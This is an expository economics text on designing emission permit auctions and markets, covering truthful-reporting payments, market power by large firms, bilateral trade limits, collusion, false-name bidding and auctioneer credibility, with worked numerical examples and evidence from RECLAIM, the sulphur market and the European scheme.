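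Under Clarke's rule, the plant with 10,000 neighbours opens because its owner values it at 8 million dollars, more than the 5 million dollars of harm to the neighbours. The owner pays the 5 million to the regulator. No neighbour can gain by misreporting their harm, since no neighbour receives any money. But about 5,000 of them lose 1,000 dollars each and would have refused consent if asked.

If the neighbours shared the owner's payment equally, each would get 500 dollars, which would leave the harmed ones 500 short. Sharing it this way would also give the unharmed a reason to lie, because a false claim of 1,000 dollars would raise the owner's bill by 1,000 and the liar's share by ten cents. If all the unharmed neighbours made such claims, the total would reach 10 million dollars and the plant would not open.

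Green and colleagues found a case in which equal refunds do little damage. If everyone believes that the others' values come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, each person's best report approaches the truth as the group grows. The proof takes some care, because the gain from distorting a report to get a larger refund shrinks at the same rate as the loss from a wrong decision. In the plant example, the gain outweighs the loss, because the decision is hardly ever close and a false claim therefore carries almost no risk.

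Tideman and Tullock conceded that, even without refunds, a voter in a large group has almost no reason to work out an accurate answer. As the payments approach zero, so does the benefit of voting, and a voter who guesses carelessly loses almost nothing. They therefore expected votes to be ill-informed, as in ordinary elections. This problem is less serious in a permit auction. A small firm has little reason to shade its bid, but it still has strong reason to know its demand, because a badly judged bid leaves it with the wrong number of permits.

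Groups can also manipulate the vote. Tideman and Tullock calculated how much voters gain if they all want more of the good than their tax shares would justify and agree to overstate their demand. Each member's gain is proportional to the square of the number of other members, so each member of a group of ten gains 81 times as much as each member of a pair.

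## Market power after the permits are issued

A firm that ends up with the wrong number of permits, because of a bad formula or because it held back in an auction, can still trade. W. David Montgomery proved in 1972 that if every firm takes the price as given, trade corrects any starting division, so the regulator can hand out permits as it likes without raising the cost of meeting the cap. This result doesn't hold when a large firm's own trades move the price, because that firm stops trading while another sale or purchase would still benefit the buyer and seller together.

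### One large firm among price-takers

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one firm can move the price and the others take it as given. The large firm chooses how many permits to buy or sell, knowing that the small firms will trade until one more permit is worth its price to them.

Suppose a large firm values its x-th permit at 12 − x/2, a group of small firms together value their x-th permit at 12 − x, and the cap is 9. At the efficient price of 9, the large firm uses 6 permits and the small firms use 3. If the large firm uses x permits, the small firms use the other 9 − x, so the price is 12 − (9 − x), or 3 + x. A large firm that starts with A permits buys x − A of them, or sells if that number is negative. Its gain is

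12x − x²/4 − (3 + x)(x − A),

which is largest when

12 − x/2 − (3 + x) = x − A, or x = 3.6 + 0.4A.

The left side of that condition is the gap between the value of another permit to the large firm and its price. The right side is the number of permits the firm buys, because each additional permit raises the price of all of them by 1. The gap is zero only if the firm neither buys nor sells permits, which happens when it starts with exactly the 6 permits it would use at the efficient outcome.

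| Large firm starts with | It uses | It trades (efficient trade) | Price | Its value for another permit | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.2 | sells 1.8 (3) | 10.2 | 8.4 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 6 | nothing (nothing) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.6 | buys 3.6 (6) | 6.6 | 10.2 | 4.32 |

A large seller keeps permits off the market to hold the price up, and emits more than is efficient. A large buyer buys fewer permits to hold the price down, and emits less than is efficient. In one numerical example, the large buyer cuts its own emissions at a cost of 10.2 per unit while the small firms emit units worth only 6.6 to them. If the large firm starts with no permits, it gains 7.2 by buying fewer, and the small firms lose 11.52.

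Trade still captures 84% of the possible gains in this example, even though the large firm always does only 60% of the trading it should, because the most valuable trades come first. Hahn proved that total costs rise as the large firm's initial holding moves away from the efficient one in either direction. Here the loss is 0.12 × (A − 6)², where A is the initial holding and 6 is the efficient one, so doubling the gap between them quadruples the loss.

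A firm's power in this market therefore depends on how much it needs to trade, and its size can be a poor guide to that. If one of the three equal firms, each with a third of demand, starts with all 9 permits and the other two take the price as given, it sells them 4.5 permits instead of 6, and society loses 1.69. That is more than the 1.08 lost when a firm with two thirds of demand starts with all 9, because the smaller firm has twice as many permits to sell.

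Malik (2001) showed in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* that a firm with market power may hold more permits than it needs, which in effect retires the surplus. Suppose a firm has 9 permits, can use only 2, and faces the same small firms. Selling all 7 spare permits would bring in 35, at a price of 5. Selling 6 brings in 36, at a price of 6, so the firm leaves one unused. In Malik's model, some cheating by other firms can benefit society because it offsets the distortion from market power.

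### Choosing the right holding

Hahn's result suggests giving the large firm the number of permits it would use at the efficient outcome and letting the small firms trade among themselves. But the regulator needs to know every firm's demand to calculate that number, which is 6 in this example. Suppose the regulator gives the large firm 6 permits, and the firm's demand line turns out to start at 15 instead of 12. The firm should now use 8 permits, but it buys only 1.2 more, and society loses 0.48.

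A regulator can't rely on a firm to report its own permit demand, because a firm that gets its permits free gains by overstating it. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) adds that even a fully informed regulator would face political obstacles to repeatedly adjusting firms' shares of permits as costs change.

In his thesis on Los Angeles, Hahn expected one electric utility to hold between 23% and 48% of the permits in a competitive market, depending on the cap and the supply of natural gas. He then simulated an extreme case in which that utility was the only buyer. With a historical supply of gas and a cap of 238 tons a day, the price of a permit to emit one ton on one day fell from $2,000 to $1,000, but the utility's share fell only from 43% to 40%.

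Hahn warned against judging the cost of market power by either number instead of by the rise in total abatement cost. That rise can be small even when the permit price halves, if the firms' costs of cutting another ton are nearly constant over the relevant range. He thought this likely in Los Angeles.

The remedy creates a problem of its own. If every firm starts with its predicted efficient holding, hardly anyone needs to trade, so no reliable price emerges to guide firms that are planning a new plant. Allocating by past emissions would start trade quickly, but it would also leave the utility needing to buy a lot. Hahn sketched several compromises:

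- The utility could get its predicted holding while the other firms got permits by past emissions and traded among themselves.
- The half-dozen largest sources could each start short by the same number of permits, so that the utility would be only one of several equal buyers.
- All firms could get 80% or 90% of their predicted holdings free, and the state could auction the rest.

The last of these works well in the example. With 90% given free, the large firm starts with 5.4 permits and ends with 5.76, at a price of 8.76. Society loses 0.04, a hundredth of the loss when the firm starts with no permits, and an auction still reveals a price. The prediction needs to be only roughly right, because small errors cause very little loss.

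### Several large firms, and permits that keep

Most concentrated markets have more than one large firm. Hahn extended his model to two large firms, each of which takes the other's final permit holding as given. He found that costs are lowest only if both firms start with exactly as many permits as they will use.

In an example from Montero's survey, market power reduces trade without changing the price, so a regulator who checked only the price would miss it. Two large firms and a group of small ones have identical costs. One large firm has twice the permits it needs and the other has none, while the small firms have exactly what they need. The large seller withholds permits to raise the price, and the large buyer buys less to lower it. These effects cancel, leaving the price at the competitive level, but the large firms trade only half as many permits as they would in a competitive market.

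When there are very few small firms, the same model predicts almost no trade, because each large firm fears moving the price that those small firms will pay. Montero finds this implausible, since the two large firms would bargain with each other. In a model by Malueg and Yates, all the firms are large and submit straight-line schedules to a market maker. Trade again falls short of the efficient amount but approaches it as firms are added. Montero objects that this result depends on letting firms vary only one feature of their schedules. Letting them vary more would probably bring back the many equilibria of uniform-price auctions.

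Large buyers lose much of their power if firms can save permits for later years. Montero describes a model he built with Matti Liski in which the regulator issues permits generously at first and then issues fewer, so firms build up a stock and later run it down. A large buyer would like to buy little now to keep the price low. But once its stock ran out, it would want more permits, and the price would jump. Small firms foresee the jump, so they refuse to sell cheaply today. The buyer would do better if it could promise never to buy again, but nobody would believe the promise.

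A large seller does not have this problem, because it gains by selling its permits slowly. In the numerical example, the large firm and the small firms have the same costs and differ only in how many permits they start with. If the large firm starts with all the permits, the opening price is 55% above the competitive level and total costs are 28% higher. If it starts with none, the opening price is about 4% too low and total costs are 7% higher. When permits can be saved, giving a dominant firm too many is therefore the more harmful mistake, whereas in the one-period example giving it none caused the larger loss.

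### When both sides keep their values private

The small firms in Hahn's model buy and sell at the market price, so their private information doesn't matter. When two large firms bargain directly, each knows only what the permits are worth to itself, and this alone can prevent a trade that would benefit both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each side's value is an independent draw from a range, and the two ranges overlap. The authors asked whether any bargaining procedure could meet four requirements together:

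- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more;
- each side does best on average by being honest, if the other is honest;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part, given its own value;
- nobody outside puts in money.

"Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a permit is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, if each side's value is private, their ranges of possible values overlap, participation is voluntary and no outsider subsidizes the trade. The result covers every procedure, including haggling, sealed offers and arbitration, because any equilibrium of any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides honestly report their values to a broker.

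Clarke payments show why efficient trade between a buyer and a seller can require a subsidy. Suppose a block of permits is worth between 0 and 12 million dollars to each side, with all values equally likely. To ensure that neither side gains by misreporting its value, the buyer must pay the seller's reported value, and the seller must receive the buyer's reported value. Each side then gains the full difference between the two values, so someone else must supply that amount. The subsidy averages 2 million dollars, counting cases with no trade as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller average subsidy.

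Without a subsidy, the best procedure for these values lets the trade happen only if the block is worth at least 3 million dollars more to the buyer than to the seller. A simple game achieves this: both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller who values the block at v million dollars asks for 2v/3 + 3 million, and a buyer who values it at v million offers 2v/3 + 1 million. If the block is worth 6 million to the seller and 8 million to the buyer, the seller asks for 7 million and the buyer offers 6.33 million, so they don't trade and a gain of 2 million is lost. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so only 16% of the total possible gain is lost.

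The theorem depends on the assumption that values can fall anywhere in their ranges. If the seller's value could only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relax a different assumption, that a party values each dollar the same however many it has. They show that efficient trade is possible if people want more of the good as they get richer and their preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. This result probably applies more to households than to large companies, which come closer to valuing every dollar the same.

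### Why more even starting shares help

The seller and buyer in that problem know which side of the trade they are on, so the seller knows to overstate its value and the buyer to understate it. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies several partners who each own a share of an object, where one will buy out the rest and their values are independent draws from the same distribution. It proves that an efficient procedure that needs no outside money and that every participant expects to gain from always exists when the partners own equal shares, and never exists when one of them owns the whole object.

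A partner that owns half of a block cannot know beforehand whether it will buy the other half or sell its own. If it overstates its value to get a better price for its half, it may end up buying the other half at too high a price.

For two equal partners the procedure is simple. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets the whole block and pays the other the difference between the bids. If values again range evenly from 0 to 12, a firm that values the block at v bids v²/24 in equilibrium. A firm that values it at 10 bids 4.17 and one that values it at 4 bids 0.67, so the first pays 3.5 for a half that is worth 5 to it and 2 to the seller. Before learning the other's bid, each partner is assured a gain on average, but it can still lose in a particular case. If the values were 10 and 6, the seller would receive 2.67 for a half worth 3 to it.

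Efficient trade is possible even when shares are quite unequal. If the partners' values are spread evenly over a range, the largest share that allows efficient trade is 79% for two partners, 82% for twenty and 88% for two hundred. Cramton and his coauthors concluded that when a government gives licences away by lottery, as American regulators had proposed for mobile telephone franchises, letting the winners resell cannot guarantee an efficient result, because each licence starts with a single owner.

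Firms can divide permits, unlike the partnership, and large firms usually value permits more than small firms do, so giving unequal firms equal numbers would be a mistake. As with the partnership, though, a firm should start near the middle of what it might want, unsure whether it will buy or sell. This is close to Hahn's advice.

Once the regulator has given the permits away, it also has to pay to correct the division, because owners can refuse to sell. Suppose the small firms own all 9 permits and the regulator wants to move 6 of them to the large firm while having every firm report honestly. Under Clarke payments, the large firm pays 36, which is the small firms' loss from giving up the permits. The small firms, each too small to affect the price, expect the market price of 9 per permit and receive 54, so the public has to cover the remaining 18. If the regulator had instead sold the 9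 permits itself under the same rule, the large firm would have paid 36 and the small firms 27. The permits would have been divided the same way, but the public would have collected 63 instead of paying 18, a difference of 81.

### Evidence from experiments and from American markets

Hahn hoped that experimenters would test his model with small groups, and the economist Robert Godby did so in the early 2000s, in laboratory markets with one dominant firm and several small ones. Dominant traders repeatedly manipulated the price much as the theory predicts, and the final efficiency depended on who had received the permits. When the same firm also dominated a market for the goods produced, permit trading could make the overall outcome worse. Because experimenters assign the values, they can measure exactly how much a manipulation reduces efficiency, which nobody can do in a real market. But the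 players have only an hour or two of experience, no regulator watching them and no reputation to protect.

The largest American test of market power came from the sulphur market, where the government gave four companies 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999. Ellerman and Montero compared total emissions from 1995 to 2003 with a simulation of perfect competition and found the two reasonably close. Liski and Montero followed the four companies individually and found that they bought heavily from 2000. Large buyers of storable permits have little market power, and a buyer using that power would not have been selling. Yet two of the four had sold about 2.6 million permits in total by the end of 2000. Montero notes that neither study compared the permit price with firms' cost of cutting another ton, which would be the direct check.

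A more troubling case is RECLAIM, the Los Angeles area's market for nitrogen oxide emissions, which opened in 1994 with about 390 participants, who received free permits based on their past emissions. Until 1999 there were more permits than emissions, and permits were cheap. Then the allocations tightened just as California's new wholesale electricity market ran short of power. The average price of a permit to emit one pound in 2000 rose from $2.25 when bought in 1999 to $21.11 when bought in 2000.

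Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, suspected that some power companies were glad to pay that much. All generators in California usually received one price, set by the most expensive plant running. If that plant emitted 5 pounds per megawatt-hour, a permit price $1 per pound higher could justify a bid $5 per megawatt-hour higher. The company would collect the extra $5 on all its output, including power from plants outside the area that needed no permits. It would therefore want to buy permits at a high price, which it could cite to regulators to justify its bids, whereas Hahn's large firm would want to buy them at a low price.

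The two economists tested this in three ways. First, they analysed 1,792 permit purchases, allowing for the year each permit covered. Companies with plants both inside and outside the area paid 21% to 27% more than other buyers for 2000 permits and 25% to 30% more for 2001 permits, but no more than others for earlier years. Second, they compared the output of 92 plants with a simulation of a competitive market. In 2000, plants in the area with high permit costs ran more, relative to that simulation, than their costs would justify. Third, they used five companies' circumstances to calculate the marginal cost that would make their bids profitable. That figure reflected all of the companies' fuel costs but only part of their permit costs.

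Each of these findings fits the suspected motive, and carelessness is harder to blame because the same buyers paid normal prices for earlier permits. Kolstad and Wolak still called their results "far from conclusive". Grid operators sometimes order a particular plant to run to keep local supply reliable, which could explain some of the extra output. Montero suggested that permit prices were high because generators rushing to sell expensive electricity were in a weak position to bargain, but he conceded that this fits the bidding evidence poorly. He also wondered how a company could justify always paying at the top of the range.

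If companies did overpay for permits to raise electricity prices, most of the harm fell on people who bought electricity. The study does not estimate how much this raised the area's cost of cutting emissions. The strategy did not require a dominant share of permits. Each buyer and seller agreed a separate price, so a company could overpay without raising the price for anyone else. Kolstad and Wolak recommended regular anonymous trading at a single price. That would have made overpaying costly, but it would also have given large buyers a reason, once again, to buy fewer permits to keep the price down.

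### The early European market

The European system began with a trial phase from 2005 to 2007. In April 2006 the first verified emissions data showed that governments had issued too many permits. The price fell sharply but didn't reach zero until the middle of 2007. Montero's 2009 survey listed the European system among markets where market power had never been an issue.

Beat Hintermann's *Market Power, Permit Allocation and Efficiency in Emission Permit Markets* (2011) adds the electricity market and reaches a different conclusion. It shows that if a firm has power over both the permit price and the price of its product, no division of free permits can restore efficiency by itself. Such a firm starts pushing the permit price up at a smaller free allocation than Hahn's model implies. His *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (2013) finds that a dominant firm may want to inflate the price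 even with no free permits.

A permit buyer can profit from a higher permit price. Suppose a power company must buy 10 million permits and sells 100 million megawatt-hours of electricity. If a one-euro rise in the permit price adds half a euro to the price of each megawatt-hour, the company pays 10 million euros more for permits and earns 50 million more from electricity. Giving it exactly the permits it needs would strengthen its incentive to seek a high price, because the higher price would no longer raise its permit bill. Separately, a company might buy permits to hurt a rival.

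Hintermann then looked at the ten largest electricity firms in the trial phase and found that firms held more permits than they needed. The manuscript *Market power in emission permit markets* (Hintermann, 2015) reported that these excess holdings were consistent with a strategy of price manipulation and that neither speculation nor insurance against unexpectedly high emissions could explain them. The published version, under the same title (Hintermann, 2017), limits the finding to "some firms'" holdings.

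This argument works by ruling out innocent explanations, so it depends on having considered all of them. A firm that was slow to sell, or that expected the price to recover, would also have ended up with too many permits. Unlike the laboratory results, the holdings data don't show what each firm's permits were worth to it. They are therefore evidence of a motive and a matching pattern, but they can't be used to measure the cost to society.

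### Limits on buying and holding

Regulators have mostly responded to large firms with numerical limits. In the north-eastern American scheme, RGGI, no bidder or group of affiliated bidders may buy more than 25% of the permits in one auction. California applies the same limit to firms that must hand in permits for their own emissions, and a 4% limit to traders with no emissions. It also caps the number of permits one company may hold at 10% of the first 25 million in the annual budget plus 2.5% of the rest, or about 9.4 million for a budget of 300 million. Permits that a firm locks away to cover its own emissions are partly exempt from this cap.

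The European Union sets no such standing limit. Its auction rules allow the auction platform to impose a maximum bid size if it sees a risk of abuse, and financial-market law forbids manipulating the permit price.

In the example, a 25% limit would let the large firm buy 2.25 of the 9 permits at auction, though it should end up with 6. Even if it bid honestly, it would need to buy the other 3.75 afterwards. Hahn's model predicts that it would buy only another 2.25, leaving it with 4.5 permits at a price of 7.5, and society would lose 1.69. The limit therefore moves some of an efficient large buyer's purchases from the auction to the later market, where its size does the most damage.

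The 25% limit does little to stop a large firm from holding back its bids. Montero's survey describes a firm that bids for nothing at the auction and buys permits only from the winners, so the limit never applies to it. In the example, the firm gets 3.6 permits at 6.6 each and gains 16.2, compared with 9 if it bid honestly in an ordinary uniform-price auction. Montero's refund would change the firm's choice, because honest bidding would then bring a gain of 27.

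Purchase limits can stop a firm from buying most of the permits in an auction to squeeze those who need them later. Holding limits guard against the same danger over a longer period, and would make it harder to accumulate idle permits like those Hintermann found. But they do little about Hahn's large seller. Given all 9 permits, that firm hoards none and uses 7.2 of them, which would be covered by any exemption for a firm's own emissions that is wide enough to let an honest large emitter comply.

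## What truthful reporting costs when bidders are few

Purchase limits restrain a large firm but don't change its incentives. Clarke payments and Montero's refund remove its reason to misreport its demand, however few bidders there are. But when there are few bidders, the regulator may collect very little revenue, firms can easily bid as a group, and an auctioneer has more to gain by lying about the bids.

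### Firms that bid as one

Suppose the cap is 9, the regulator uses Clarke payments, and firms A and B merge. Before the merger, they paid 24.75 each, or 49.5 together. The merged firm pays only for what C loses. C alone would get all 9 permits, worth 67.5 to it, but it now gets 3, worth 31.5, so the merged firm pays 36. If all three firms merge, they get the 9 permits for nothing because no other bidder loses any.

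Emissions don't change, because the merged firm still does best by reporting its true joint demand and each plant still gets 3 permits. In a plain uniform-price auction, the same pair would buy 3.6 permits instead of 6 if C bid truthfully. But the merged firm pays 6 per permit while C pays 8.25, so firms can profit from a merger that doesn't lower their operating costs.

A minimum price, or reserve price, limits the lost revenue. If the regulator refuses to sell any permit for less than 8, it acts like an extra bidder that offers 8 for every permit, so truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy. A cap that follows a damage curve works in a similar way, except that the minimum rises with each permit issued. The table shows total public revenue in the three-firm example.

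| | Cap of 9 | Cap of 9, minimum price of 8 | Cap set by the damage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 74.25 | 75 | 76.5 |
| Two bidding as one | 60.75 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| All three bidding as one | 0 | 72 | 40.5 |

The minimum price can be wrong. If all three firms' lines started at 10 instead of 12, the firms would buy only 6 permits at the minimum price of 8, while the efficient total would be 7.5.

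The revenue objection is weak when there are three separate firms. The truthful auction raises 74.25, compared with 54 from a uniform-price auction in which all three understate their demand. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, add that if firms' values are drawn independently, every auction that is always efficient and charges losers nothing raises the same amount on average. A regulator that wants more revenue must therefore risk an inefficient allocation, for example by setting a minimum price.

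### A cartel of every firm

Firms can also coordinate their bids without merging. Klemperer (2002) complained that the auction literature largely studies a fixed number of bidders who don't cooperate. Montero did consider cooperation, and proved that under his refund a cartel profits most when one member bids the group's true joint demand and the others bid nothing.

In the example with the damage curve, the cartel's net bill equals the damage, as it would for a single owner of all three firms. Its profit is therefore the firms' benefits minus the damage, which is largest at the efficient total. The firms gain all of the possible 54, instead of the 18 they would have gained separately, and the public is left with just enough money to cover the damage.

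A cartel's members don't know each other's values either, so Montero designed a scheme for them. Each member reports its demand to the cartel, receives the permits it would have won by bidding alone, and pays what it would have paid minus an agreed share of the cartel's savings. The savings are 36 here, so with equal shares each member saves 12 and pays 13.5 instead of 25.5. A member that hides its demand from the cartel and bids separately in the official auction loses that 12.

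Under the taxes of Dasgupta and colleagues, each firm's tax includes a credit calculated from the other firms' reports. Members of a cartel can raise one another's credits by exaggerating their reports together, so the cartel would not choose the efficient total.

Montero's result depends on side payments, because one member buys everything. He thought these would be easy to arrange, since permits change hands anyway. Without side payments, the firms could agree to each bid as if its line started at 7.2. Together they would get 5.4 permits, and each would gain 10.8 instead of 6. But a firm that broke the agreement by bidding honestly would gain 19.4, and the other two would gain 3.1 each. Montero argued that such agreements would fail because members who don't know each other's demand can't tell cheating from a real need for permits.

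Each firm could instead ask for exactly 3 permits whatever the price, which requires no side payments or policing. The public would then lose 9 if the damage curve sets the cap, and all its revenue if the cap is fixed.

The regulator must also stick to its damage curve. With a cap of 9 fixed in advance, the full cartel has no reason to report its demand, so the regulator learns nothing from its bid about what the next cap should be. A regulator that suspected a cartel might want to withhold the refund, but a cartel that expected this would ask for about 5.1 permits instead of 9. The result therefore depends on the regulator being willing to pay a large refund to a group it knows to be colluding. Montero notes that antitrust authorities may object even if the permit market is unharmed, because collusion there can spread to the members' other markets.

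### Rules that no group can beat

A regulator might prefer a rule under which participants never gain by colluding. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies a buyer who wants identical units from several suppliers with private costs, and notes that the main results carry over to selling. If members of a group can exchange both money and units, the only rule they can't exploit is a price per unit fixed in advance, plus lump sums that don't depend on any report.

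If one firm's report could change what another firm gains, the second could bribe the first to misreport. To prevent this, each firm must face prices that nobody else can influence. If two firms faced different prices, the one with the lower price could buy permits for the other. All firms must therefore pay the same price for every permit, as they would under an emissions tax.

The regulator gives up control over the total and learns nothing that could improve the price, so it is in effect setting a tax without consulting the firms.

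If firms can coordinate their reports but can't pay each other, the regulator has slightly more freedom. It can announce a list of prices, start with the lowest, and raise the price for the remaining firms whenever one drops out. To keep the price down, a group member that wanted to drop out would have to stay and buy a permit for more than it was worth to that firm, and the others couldn't compensate it. Even so, Hagen proves that no rule of this kind can always give a fixed number of permits to the firms that value them most. If the firms' values are independent draws from one distribution, a buyer or seller who cares only about net revenue does no better with several prices than with one.

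Montero's auction fails Hagen's test because a full cartel gains 36. The two results are compatible because Hagen's rules make collusion unprofitable, while Montero's allow it to be profitable but ensure that the most profitable collusion harms only public revenue.

### What bidders did when they could talk

Laboratory experiments show how readily bidders collude, though not under Clarke payments. Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009), in *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*, tested three formats on 324 students at the University of Virginia:

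- a sealed-bid auction in which all winners paid the highest losing bid;
- a sealed-bid auction in which winners paid what they had bid;
- a clock auction, in which the price rose in steps and bidders said how many permits they still wanted until demand fell to the supply.

Half the students played firms that needed two permits per unit of production, as a coal plant might, and half played firms that needed one. No permit could sell below a reserve price of 2 dollars.

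With twelve bidders who couldn't communicate, all three formats raised about as much as a competitive market would. The researchers then ran longer series of auctions with six bidders, costs that stayed the same from one auction to the next, permits firms could save, and a spot market after each auction. In some sessions, bidders could also discuss their plans in a chat room. The competitive price averaged $3.60.

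| | Auction price, no chat | Spot price, no chat | Auction price, chat | Spot price, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, one price | 3.21 | 3.20 | 2.66 | 2.86 |
| Sealed bids, pay as bid | 3.11 | 3.07 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| Clock | 2.75 | 3.01 | 2.31 | 2.96 |

The clock auctions raised the least, with or without chat, and 38% of those with chat stopped at the reserve price. Bidders in a clock auction only have to agree on quantities, whereas in a sealed-bid auction they must also coordinate prices. One student proposed to "bid for fewer permits earlier on so we can get permits cheaper". The researchers could not establish that chat lowered revenue in pay-as-bid auctions.

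The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer bidders from the effects of the other changes in the longer series. A low price without chat doesn't prove tacit collusion either, since in the two formats with a single price each bidder has its own reason to hold back. The drop in price when chat began is clearer evidence of collusion, because nothing else changed. Efficiency stayed around 95% after spot trading, so collusion mostly cost the seller money. Collusion also left a gap between auction and spot prices that a regulator could look for in a real market. In the clock auctions with chat, permits sold for 2.31 and then traded at 2.96.

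Burtraw and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with three bidders and six units, in which a pay-as-bid auction raised 151 and a clock auction only 40. Outside the laboratory, Telekom Austria announced before a 2001 spectrum auction that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks if its five rivals behaved similarly. Bidding stopped after a couple of rounds, and each bidder won two blocks. In Virginia's 2004 auction of nitrogen oxide permits, a large bidder appeared to cut its requests gradually to find the point where the price would stop rising. The auctioneer had not published total demand, and Burtraw and colleagues believe the bidder would have ended the auction sooner if it had seen that figure.

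Clarke payments or Montero's refund would have removed that bidder's reason to hold back, though not the gain from an agreement.

### Plants that need a minimum number of permits

The examples so far assume that each further permit is worth less to a firm than the last. This isn't true of a plant that can't run below a certain size, because its last few permits make all the earlier ones useful. Ausubel and Milgrom show that Clarke payments can then produce very poor results, even though honesty remains a dominant strategy.

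Suppose the cap is 9 and firms A, B and C can each use exactly 3 permits, worth 30 to each firm. A fourth firm, D, plans a plant that needs all 9 permits and is worth 50. The three small firms should win, because their permits are worth 90 in total. If A were absent, B and C would still win and get the same combined value of 60. A's presence therefore doesn't reduce what the others get, so A pays nothing, and neither do B and C. The public receives nothing for permits that D would have bought for 50. If C dropped out, A and B would each have to pay 20, so revenue would rise from 0 to 40.

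Now suppose that 3 permits are worth only 10 to each small firm. With truthful reports, D wins and pays 30. But if A, B and C each claim a value of 30, they win all 9 permits and pay nothing. Each gains 10, the public loses the 30 that D would have paid, and the total value of the allocation falls by 20. A firm could not profit by exaggerating alone, because A would have to claim more than 30 to win and would then pay 30 for permits worth 10.

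One company can pose as all three bidders. Suppose it values the 9 permits at 30. It would have to pay 50 to beat D under its own name. But if it registers three subsidiaries and each claims to value 3 permits at 30, it gets all 9 free.

With ordinary falling values, the incentives are reversed. If A and B merged, they would pay 36 by bidding as one firm and 49.5 by bidding under their two old names, so merging lowers their payment. In the first example with D, by contrast, merging would raise the three small firms' total payment from 0 to 50, so they would decline a merger that created up to 50 of real value.

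Ausubel and Milgrom prove that none of these problems can arise if the items are substitutes for every bidder. Identical permits are substitutes for a bidder when each additional permit is worth no more to it than the one before. If the condition fails for even one bidder, all the problems appear for some values of the other bidders. Baisa observes that these criticisms therefore don't apply to ordinary sales of identical goods, though Rothkopf argued that Vickrey auctions are vulnerable to collusion in those sales too.

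Checking who owns each bidder would stop the use of false names, but it wouldn't stop three independent firms from lying together. A minimum price of 5 per permit would stop both, because the small firms would each have to pay 15 for permits worth 10. A minimum of 3 would be too low, because each would pay only 9. The minimum of 5 would also raise 45 in the first example.

Ausubel and Milgrom propose a stricter standard, under which no group of bidders could make a better deal with the seller. D would pay 50, so the winners would have to pay at least 50 in total. But any rule that collected this much and always chose the efficient winners would give some of them a reason to understate their values. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that the Vickrey design is useful as a reference point but unlikely as a practical auction. That judgement seems too harsh for permits whose value falls smoothly, but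 it is harder to dismiss where a few large plants account for most of the demand and none can run on half its permits.

### An auctioneer who can misstate the bids

Vickrey worried that a seller could insert a false bid just below the top one, and the same worry applies to Clarke payments for permits. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) analyse an auctioneer who breaks the rules only in ways that no single bidder could detect. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted that his firm had once charged a trusting customer the full amount of his mail-in bid on every lot.

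The regulator has more to gain from inventing rival bids when one bidder is large. With a cap of 9, firm A owes 24.75 for its 3 permits, but the regulator could pretend that B and C had bid 9 for every extra permit and charge A 27. If A and B merged, it could charge them 54 instead of 36. The most it can overcharge a firm without changing the division of permits is the firm's discount on the uniform price, which grows with the firm's share. The auctioneer is therefore most tempted to cheat where the firms' incentives make Clarke payments most useful.

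Akbarpour and Li consider auctions of one item that maximize revenue and charge only the winner. They find that such an auction can have any two of three properties but not all three: each bidder acts only once, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and the auctioneer has no reason to cheat. If bids are sealed and the winner pays its own bid, honest bidding is not a dominant strategy. In an ascending auction, bidders may have to act more than once. The auctioneer has no reason to cheat in an ascending auction because inventing a higher bid risks driving away the last real bidder.

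Akbarpour and Li's *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020) extends the ascending auction to several units, but each bidder either wins or doesn't, so it does not cover firms that want varying numbers of permits. Ausubel designed an ascending auction for such firms. In the example, B and C together want exactly 9 permits when the price reaches 7.5. As the price rises further, they want fewer, and A wins each permit they give up at the current price. By the time the price reaches 9, A has won 3 permits and owes 24.75, the same as its Clarke payment.

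That design does not by itself stop a regulator that deals with each firm privately from cheating. The regulator could say nothing to A until the price reached 9, then claim that B and C had suddenly cut their demand, and charge A 27 for the 3 permits. Unlike the seller of a single item, the regulator would run no risk, because it can watch total demand and stop in time.

Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears if bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same moment. Montero suggested a narrower disclosure, in which the regulator shows each firm its own residual supply curve so that the firm can check its refund. This reveals little about any one firm when there are hundreds, but with two firms and a fixed cap it reveals the rival's entire bid. Publishing demand during a clock auction lets a cartel check whether its members are keeping their agreement. Ausubel and Milgrom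 point out that encryption can let bidders verify a result without seeing the bids, which would avoid both drawbacks.

The regulator could also lie about the damage, which Montero's firms may be unable to check. If a single owner bids honestly and the regulator then claims that every unit does 9 of harm, the owner still gets 9 permits but pays 81 instead of 40.5. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find a similar weakness when a seller privately knows its own cost. In that case, no auction in which bidders act only once can be both credible and optimal for the seller, though an ascending auction can. More simply, a permit regulator can publish the damage curve before anyone bids.

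### Values the regulator can use again

Even an honest auctioneer learns what permits are worth to each firm. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) argued in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* that fear of cheating and reluctance to reveal true values help explain why sellers seldom use Vickrey auctions.

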